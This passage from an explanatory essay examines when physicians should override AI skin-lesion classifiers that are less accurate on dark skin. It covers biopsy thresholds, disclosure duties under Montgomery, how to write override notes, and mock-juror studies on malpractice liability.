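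A second worry is that patients with dark skin will have more biopsies. In the example, biopsying every patch on dark skin that the tool labelled "low risk" would mean 540 needless biopsies to find 30 cancers, or 18 for each cancer. Doing the same on light skin would mean 108 needless biopsies for each cancer, so the extra biopsies would at least find cancer more often in patients with dark skin.

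But each biopsy may do them more harm. According to research cited in *Multi-ancestry meta-analysis of keloids uncovers novel susceptibility loci in diverse populations*, keloids, which are raised scars that spread beyond the original wound, affect about 1 in 30 Black Americans, whose risk is roughly 20 times that of White Americans. A British study cited there found excess scarring in 2.4% of Black patients, 1.1% of Asian patients and 0.4% of White patients. Skin injuries can also leave dark marks, which are especially common and often more severe in types IV to VI. *Post-inflammatory Hyperpigmentation in Skin of Color* reports that these marks can last for months or years without treatment.

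The threshold for a biopsy should depend on how much harm it would do the particular patient. If it would do him twice as much harm as the 3% threshold assumes, perhaps because he has had keloids before, the threshold rises to about 5.8%. The 5.3% chance of cancer in the patch would then be slightly too low for a biopsy, but it would still justify a referral, which leaves no scar. A dermatologist could then decide whether the biopsy was worth it. A physician who wants to override the tool because of skin tone should therefore usually consider a referral first, unless the wait would be long.

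If doctors overrode every "low risk" result on dark skin, those patients would also lose the early reassurance that a good tool gives other patients. Of the more than 650,000 people who entered the NHS's urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, 120,000 waited longer than the standard 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out, NHS England reports. Skin Analytics told NICE that doctors already send people from Black and Asian ethnic groups to slow, routine waiting lists more often, because doctors are less accurate at assessing their lesions. The company has an interest in saying this, but its claim fits the evidence on physicians' accuracy.

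The four-part test addresses much of this objection because it doesn't permit routine overrides. Even with a sensitivity of 70%, the tool remains useful for some lesions on dark skin. If the pre-test probability is 4%, a physician without the tool would refer the patient, but a "low risk" result lowers the chance of cancer to about 2%, and the patient avoids the referral. Doctors who doubt the tool's "low risk" results can also still act on its warnings. Mandatory review of every benign result, which NICE asks for with DERM, does slow care somewhat for dark-skinned patients, but the delay is easier to defend because NICE has tied the review to a three-year plan for collecting the missing evidence.

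A physician who knows that the tool is poor on dark skin may still have reason to use it, but only within a narrow range of pre-test probabilities. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two further thresholds, from Pauker and Kassirer, that set this range. Below the lower one, a disease is too unlikely for a test to be worth doing, and above the upper one, it is so likely that the doctor should act without the test. If the test itself costs nothing, the invented tool can change the decision on dark skin only when the pre-test probability is between about 1.7% and 5.8%. On light skin, the range is about 1.3% to 27%.

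With a pre-test probability of 10%, then, the physician in the example did not need to run the tool on the patch, because she should refer the patient whatever the result. That is a fair objection to a doctor who keeps running a tool on such lesions and ignores every reassuring result. It is weaker when an assistant takes the photographs before the doctor sees the patient, or when the doctor learns of the tool's limits only afterwards. Having run a tool does not oblige her to accept a result she has good reason to doubt. The best protection against picking results to suit herself is to decide beforehand what each result would change.

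### Telling the patient about lower accuracy

If the physician relies on the tool, she may have to tell the patient that it is less accurate on skin like his. The leading British case on what doctors must disclose is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk, because she believed that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section. The baby was injured during the birth, and the court held that the doctor should have told Mrs Montgomery about the risk.

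Under *Montgomery*, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court refused to define materiality by percentages, because it depends on the nature of the harm and the alternatives as well as the size of the risk.

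Berz applies this test to AI. If doctors know that a tool is less reliable for a patient's group, the added risk of misdiagnosis may be a material risk that they must disclose. If nobody has validated the tool for that group and there is no known deficit, she thinks the duty to disclose may not apply, because it depends on a clinically significant risk to the patient, not on abstract uncertainty.

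In the running example, a patient with darker skin still has a 5.3% chance of cancer after a "low risk" result, compared with 0.9% for a patient with light skin, because the tool is known to be less accurate on darker skin. Most people would surely want to know that before agreeing to leave a patch alone. *Montgomery* does not automatically extend from treatment to diagnosis, since the court treated the choice of which investigations to consider as a matter of professional skill. But a doctor who recommends against a biopsy based on the tool's result is asking the patient to accept a risk, and under *Montgomery* the patient has a say in that.

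Berz's distinction is less convincing where a tool is untested, because it lets a developer spare doctors an awkward conversation by never measuring accuracy on dark skin. *Montgomery* protects the particular patient as well as the reasonable one. If a patient asks whether the tool works on skin like his, the doctor knows that the answer matters to him, and she probably must tell him that nobody has tested it properly. NICE's guidance on DERM goes further than Berz in one respect, by stating that people need to give informed consent before anyone uses AI in their care.

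A doctor cannot keep quiet about the tool's weakness just because patients who knew about it would all ask for biopsies. Mrs Montgomery's doctor reasoned in much the same way about caesareans, and the court rejected that reasoning. But the doctor does not have to offer every procedure a patient might want. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a summary by a set of London barristers, explains that under a later Supreme Court decision, professional practice determines which alternatives are reasonable, subject to the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests. If no responsible body of doctors would biopsy the stable forearm mole, the doctor need not offer a biopsy. If some would biopsy it and others would photograph it and look again in three months, she must mention both options.

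The explanation can be short. The court warned against bombarding patients with technical information, and a table of sensitivities by skin type would help very few of them. The physician could say that the program misses more cancers on dark skin, so its result does not settle the question, and that she recommends a biopsy. She should then explain the risk of a keloid or a lasting dark mark. She should give her own recommendation because, as Berz argues, patients are badly placed to decide between a doctor and a machine when they cannot assess either.

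### The same test for pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters, which estimate the level of oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, also have this problem. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* cites evidence that they may overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, which has led to delayed treatment and higher mortality.

Suppose a patient with dark skin is struggling to breathe, but the oximeter gives a reassuring reading. The device's known error makes the oxygen level look higher than it is, so it supports overriding the reading to give more care. The doctor can then measure the oxygen directly with a blood sample from an artery. If the reading were low, she could not use the same evidence to dismiss it, because the true level might well be lower still. If a healthy patient with no symptoms had a normal reading at a routine check-up, his skin colour alone would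 not justify a painful blood test.

Evidence about the tool is a little easier to apply to oximeters than to skin-lesion classifiers. Oximeters all rely on light passing through pigmented skin, so a problem in several models is some reason to suspect another. Two skin-lesion classifiers may have been trained on entirely different images, so a doctor has much less reason to assume that they share a weakness.

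## What a documented reason does in the record and in court

The physician in the running case decides to biopsy the patch on the sole. She has good reasons, and writing them in the patient's record takes her about a minute.

Writing down the reason for an override makes a clinician check that reason. She may think the tool is bad on dark skin, but when she has to put this in the record, she may notice that she doesn't know whether it is true of this particular tool. The note is also evidence. If the patient complains two years later, the clinician will probably have forgotten the consultation, and the note will be the best guide to what she knew at the time. A hospital can also compare many doctors' notes with the biopsy results to find out which patients a tool fails on.

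A hospital analyst can work with a few fixed fields in the physician's note, such as the tool's result, the body site and a reason picked from a list. A court would learn little from them and would want to read what the physician saw and how she weighed it.

### A weak note and a sound one

A weak note might read "Disagree with AI. Biopsy." It shows that the clinician saw the result and rejected it, but not whether she had measured the lesion first or was just in a bad mood.

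Suppose that the tool's label excludes soles and that its developer has published no accuracy figures for type VI skin. A sound note might read:

> Dark patch, left sole. Patient says it has grown over about four months. Now 8 mm, uneven colour, irregular edge. Decided to biopsy before I ran the tool. Tool version 3.2: "low risk". Label excludes soles, and I know of no accuracy figures for type VI skin, so I have not relied on the result. Explained this and the risk of a keloid or dark mark from the biopsy. No past keloids. Patient agrees. Biopsy today. I will phone with the result within two weeks and refer to dermatology if it is malignant or unclear.

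The patch's growth is almost enough on its own to justify the biopsy, and another doctor can check it against the patient's account and any later photograph. The version number matters because the same label can mean different things in different releases, as with DERM. The follow-up plan guards against a doctor taking the right biopsy but nobody reading the report.

The clinician does not write that the tool misses melanomas on dark skin, because she has no figures to show it. If she wrote that and the developer later produced a good study showing otherwise, her note would contain a false statement alongside a good reason for overriding the tool.

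A complete note can still record a bad decision. Suppose another doctor writes, "Tool version 3.2: high risk. Trained mostly on light skin, unreliable on type VI. Looks benign to me. Reassured, no follow-up." He has recorded the output, the version, a limitation and a decision. But his reason fails the four-part test, because a tool's tendency to miss cancers on dark skin is no reason to dismiss its warning. Writing his reason down might have led him to notice the mistake. If the lesion is a melanoma, the note proves that he saw the warning and rejected it for a bad reason.

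### Reasons written after the outcome

A doctor who adds her reason after reading the pathologist's report already knows the diagnosis. She may remember that the lesion had an irregular edge but forget that she thought little of it at the time. Even if she is sincere, nobody reading the record can separate what she thought then from what she worked out later. A note written before the result is better evidence of her reasoning because she wrote it without knowing whether she would turn out to be right.

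Reasons written after the biopsy results also mislead a hospital that wants to learn from them. Suppose a doctor biopsies 40 lesions that a tool rated low risk, and four are melanomas. She had noticed an irregular edge on 30 of the 40, including all four melanomas. If she had recorded her reasons at the time of each biopsy, the hospital could see that about 13% of the lesions with irregular edges were melanomas. If she wrote reasons only for the four melanomas, every note would mention an irregular edge, and the hospital might conclude that a lesion with one is almost certainly melanoma.

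Doctors sometimes have to add to a record later, for instance after a patient phones with a detail he forgot. The addition can still be useful if the doctor gives its real date and her reason for making it. If she passes it off as part of the original note, a court may stop trusting anything else she wrote, and electronic record systems usually log when each entry was made.

### What doctors write when software demands a reason

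Hospitals have long asked doctors to give reasons for overriding software warnings about the drugs they prescribe. A warning might concern an allergy, a dose too high for weak kidneys or two drugs that interact badly. Doctors can usually override it, and many systems then prompt them for a reason.

Doctors often override these warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found override rates between 49% and 96%. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers who checked a sample against patients' records judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. The proportion ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for advice about kidney function.

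The written reasons were often useless. Grizzle and colleagues examined overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres in 2007. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious interaction warnings, yet 53% of the responses amounted to "no reason provided". The researchers rated only 20% of the reasons as clinically useful to somebody checking the order. Requiring a reason therefore does not guarantee that a doctor has thought about the decision.

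Alert fatigue is part of the explanation. Clinicians who see many warnings, most of them unimportant, start to dismiss them without reading. A 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians by Ancker and colleagues found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. A doctor who has already clicked through several pointless requests for a reason is unlikely to answer the next one thoughtfully.

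A physician usually runs a skin tool on purpose, for a lesion she is already thinking about, so she may take a request for a reason more seriously than she would with a drug warning. If an assistant photographs every mole and the software asks for a reason each time the doctor disagrees, the same fatigue could set in. Nanji's figures also show the value of sorting overrides by type. Doctors were right in 53% of their overrides of drug warnings overall, but they were nearly always right about allergies and nearly always wrong about kidneys. A hospital could apply this to a skin tool by counting overrides separately for soles, flagged lesions and dark skin.

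### Keeping the tool's original report

No one can compare a doctor's decision with the AI tool's advice if the advice wasn't saved. In many systems, the doctor edits the AI's report and the software saves the corrected version over the original. *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving a copy of the AI's report that can't be changed, before any doctor sees it, and storing the doctor's final version beside it.

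In their system, a language model that can process images generates a report from a photograph of the skin, with a leading diagnosis and some alternatives. The software tidies the report and locks it. A physician then confirms, removes or adds diagnoses to produce a final report. The software compares the two reports by checking whether the leading diagnoses are identical, then whether they are spelled similarly, then whether one report's leading diagnosis appears among the other's alternatives, and finally whether the reports share any diagnosis.

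Panagoulias and colleagues tested this on 21 cases from a public collection. The leading diagnosis was identical in 15 (71.4%), and every pair of reports shared at least one diagnosis. They call this 100% "comprehensive concordance", which overstates the agreement. If the AI listed a harmless mole first and melanoma last, and the physician reversed the order, the pair would count as concordant, even though the patient would go home under the AI's report and have a biopsy under the physician's. The spelling test is also risky because "melanoma" and "melanosis", a term for dark pigmentation that is often harmless, would pass the paper's threshold on common measures of spelling similarity.

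Agreement was also easy to reach because the physicians edited the AI's report instead of writing their own, so a physician who changed nothing would agree with it perfectly. The paper gives the number of complete pairs as 21 in one place and 19 in another, and the share of cases in which the physician reordered the diagnoses as both 23.8% and 36.8%. It is therefore useful as a design for a record but provides very little evidence of how often doctors and AI agree.

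Locking the original report is a good design because it prevents later disputes about what the tool advised and keeps a software update from replacing the old answer. However, the system, as the paper describes it, logs what the physician changed but not why. A hospital that wanted to learn from overrides would need to add a short reason and the eventual biopsy result. With only the two reports, it could see that doctors often move melanoma up the list for lesions on the sole, but not whether they were right or what they had noticed.

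### How mock jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Almost no real cases show how courts treat these decisions, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Tobia and colleagues used the ovarian cancer example from Price and colleagues' legal grid. They recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed the comprehension checks. Each read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard chemotherapy dose and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

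*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, not a jury.

| AI's advice and the physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
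|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a physician most harshly when the AI recommended standard care and she rejected the advice. Among US adults, that penalty shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two experiments, a drop too large to attribute to chance, although the samples may have differed. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, participants in the later experiment judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. Price and colleagues' grid implies that the physician who rejected it and gave standard care should have fared much better.

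A physician who overrides "low risk" for the patch on the sole is likewise rejecting advice to give nonstandard care, so such jurors should judge her at least as favorably as a physician who follows it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the study allowed only two doses and the patient always came to harm. The AI was therefore wrong whenever the physician accepted its advice and right whenever she rejected it. Participants may have been punishing physicians for ignoring correct advice rather than for disagreeing with an AI.

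A trial in *NEJM AI* looked at diagnosis. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) presented more than 1,300 members of the public with lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. In one version the radiologist used no AI. In the others an AI had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these comparisons for the brain case:

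| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. An AI that agreed with him helped him little, if at all, because the gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. An AI that correctly contradicted him left him about 17 percentage points worse off.

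According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants who were told the AI's error rates judged radiologists who had disagreed with it less harshly. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that people overestimate how accurate AI is, so contradicting it looks more careless than it should.

These rates could matter a great deal in a case about a skin tool. About five in six of DermaSensor's warnings in its main trial were false alarms, and a jury that knew this might be more forgiving of a doctor who dismissed one. For a patient with type VI skin, usually nobody has measured the rate that jurors need. A lawyer could instead quote the tool's overall rate, which might make it look much more reliable than it is for this patient. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the trial's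 investigators, says he expects a basic understanding of a program's strengths and weaknesses to be relevant in court. A physician who recorded the tool's known limits at the time could more easily show that understanding.

### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working makes a difference. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, 282 people read about a patient who came to an emergency department with stroke symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

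For half the participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. For the rest, he read it without the AI and then again with it. He reached the same wrong conclusion in every reading. Of the 142 people in the single-read group, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read group. The true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

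The radiologist rejected the AI's answer in both groups, so AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* cannot be right to suggest that the single read may look like passive deference to the machine. More likely, jurors gave him credit for looking twice, or for forming his own view before he saw the AI's. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. If the early independent view is what counts, a note such as "planned biopsy before running the tool" might have a similar effect with almost no extra work, but nobody has tested this.

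### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments varied the patient's skin tone, whether the physician had written down a reason, or how good the reason was. The evidence that a documented reason helps in court is therefore indirect. It consists of the double-read result, the effect of error rates, and the general experience of lawyers and insurers that records matter.

The diagnostic experiments also tested only one kind of disagreement, in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI correctly detected. Axios covered this work on 23 November 2026 under the headline "Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy", and Das, in *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*, repeated the warning for physicians who reject AI recommendations in general. That warning is too broad, because a physician who biopsies a lesion that a tool cleared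 has not missed anything, and mock jurors have not been asked to judge such a case.

Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could shift the results in either direction. Jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and deliberate together, whereas these participants read a short text and answered alone. Most claims settle before reaching a jury, although Tobia and colleagues point out that both sides negotiate with a jury's likely decision in mind. German physicians were more lenient than the public in the dosing experiment, so a medical board or a court-appointed expert might also judge an override more leniently than a jury would.

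Every participant also learned that the patient had been harmed. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor's real risk depends on how often harm occurs as well as on how jurors judge it. In the previous section's invented example, a patch on dark skin that was rated "low risk" still had a 5.3% chance of being cancer. A physician who accepted that result for 1,000 such patients would miss about 53 cancers. If one in ten of those led to a trial and jurors found against her half the time, she would lose two or three cases. If she biopsied all 1,000, she would find nearly all the cancers, and the harm she might be sued for would mostly be scarring. Even if jurors somewhat disliked doctors who contradict AI, the biopsy would probably carry less legal risk for her.

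### Claims so far

The few real claims cannot yet confirm or correct the experiments. NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI, but these are only allegations, and AI may turn out to have had nothing to do with the harm. Sokol's September 2026 article about them, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also discusses referrals to the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, and recording why a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice.

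Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He does not take this as a sign of safety, and warns that physicians can put themselves in legal jeopardy by following AI advice that departs from the standard of care.

The number may be low for several reasons. Patients often sue years after an injury, and many clinics have only recently started using these tools. A missed melanoma can take a long time to become apparent. AI may also have played an unnoticed part in some existing claims because the doctor never recorded using it. If more doctors document their use of AI, the number of claims that mention it may rise even if harm to patients does not.

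### Defensive medicine

Critics of documentation fear that it leads doctors to choose whatever will look best in the record. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) cites research in which physicians who worried about malpractice suits ordered more tests and procedures, referred more patients to specialists and restricted the kinds of work they took on. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read her note might biopsy every lesion that a tool flags, because skipping a biopsy would be hard to defend if the lesion turned out to be cancer. With a device like DermaSensor, most of those biopsies would find a low-risk lesion.

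Interviews suggest that some physicians worry about the legal consequences of how they respond to an AI's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom was concerned that recording whether she had accepted or rejected an AI's advice could affect her liability. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?", and doctors were wary of the legal risk when their assessment did not match the AI's recommendation.

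Some doctors protect themselves by asking a colleague. A physician in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) felt much more comfortable prescribing a drug after speaking to the patient's specialist and documenting it, and almost all the physicians in that study wanted to keep consulting people they trusted even when they agreed with the AI. The same physician appears in the 2025 paper, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence. Whether this is defensive medicine depends on what the colleague adds. A dermatologist who examines the patch on the sole may well improve the diagnosis, but a hurried phone call made only to be documented delays the patient's care and helps only the doctor who makes it.

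A note can also discourage defensive medicine. Without a record, a biopsy may be a doctor's only protection in case the stable forearm mole later turns out to be cancer. If she can write that the mole is small and unchanged, that she would have judged it low risk without the tool, and that she will look again in three months, she has a defence without doing a biopsy. The double-read experiment gives this argument a little support, since jurors viewed the radiologist more favourably even though the patient had no additional test. But about half the jurors still sided with the patient, which many doctors would not find reassuring.

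The effect of liability on physicians' use of AI is also hard to predict. A theoretical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds that physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear being blamed. When liability is heavy, they may use it too much, because the threat of liability has pushed the developer to make the tool more accurate. The model includes no data on real physicians, but it is a reason not to assume that stricter rules will only increase or only decrease their use of AI.

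### Silent agreement

If doctors must give a reason only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing is less work. If an override note takes two minutes, a doctor who disagrees with six results in a day spends twelve minutes more than a colleague who accepts them all. The colleague also leaves no reasoning for anyone to criticise. This adds to any inclination doctors already have to agree. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* cites work by McLaughlin and Spiess, who suggest that people follow algorithms too readily partly because they treat the recommendation as the default.

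FSMB's guidance is open to this objection because it asks for a written rationale only for departures. The obvious remedy is to require a reason for following the tool as well, as the lawyer Dan Silverboard advises. A physician who accepts "low risk" for the patch on the sole would then have to write why, and "the tool said so" would look as inadequate as "disagree with AI". That seems right for the patch, because leaving it is riskier than testing it, and it would be strange to require a reason only for the safer decision.

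If the remedy applied to every result, however, it would probably fail for the same reason the drug alerts did. Doctors accept most results from a good tool, and if they had to justify each one, they would soon paste in the same sentence. The useful reasons would be hard to find among hundreds of useless ones, and a busy doctor might stop using the tool.

A better rule would require a written reason when a patient leaves without a test despite some cause for concern, whatever the tool's result. That covers a doctor who dismisses a warning, one who accepts reassurance about a changing lesion, and one who relies on a tool for a patient or body site that its label excludes. Other cases would need only the automatic record of the tool's output and version, plus a line about the decision. A biopsy after a "low risk" result would still merit a short reason, mainly because the hospital can compare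 that reason with the pathologist's report and learn something about the tool.

Under such a rule, the doctor who accepts the tool's "low risk" rating for the stable forearm mole could write, "4 mm, unchanged since last year's photograph. Tool version 3.2 rated it low risk. No figures for type VI skin, but I would not biopsy this even without the tool's result. Recheck in three months."
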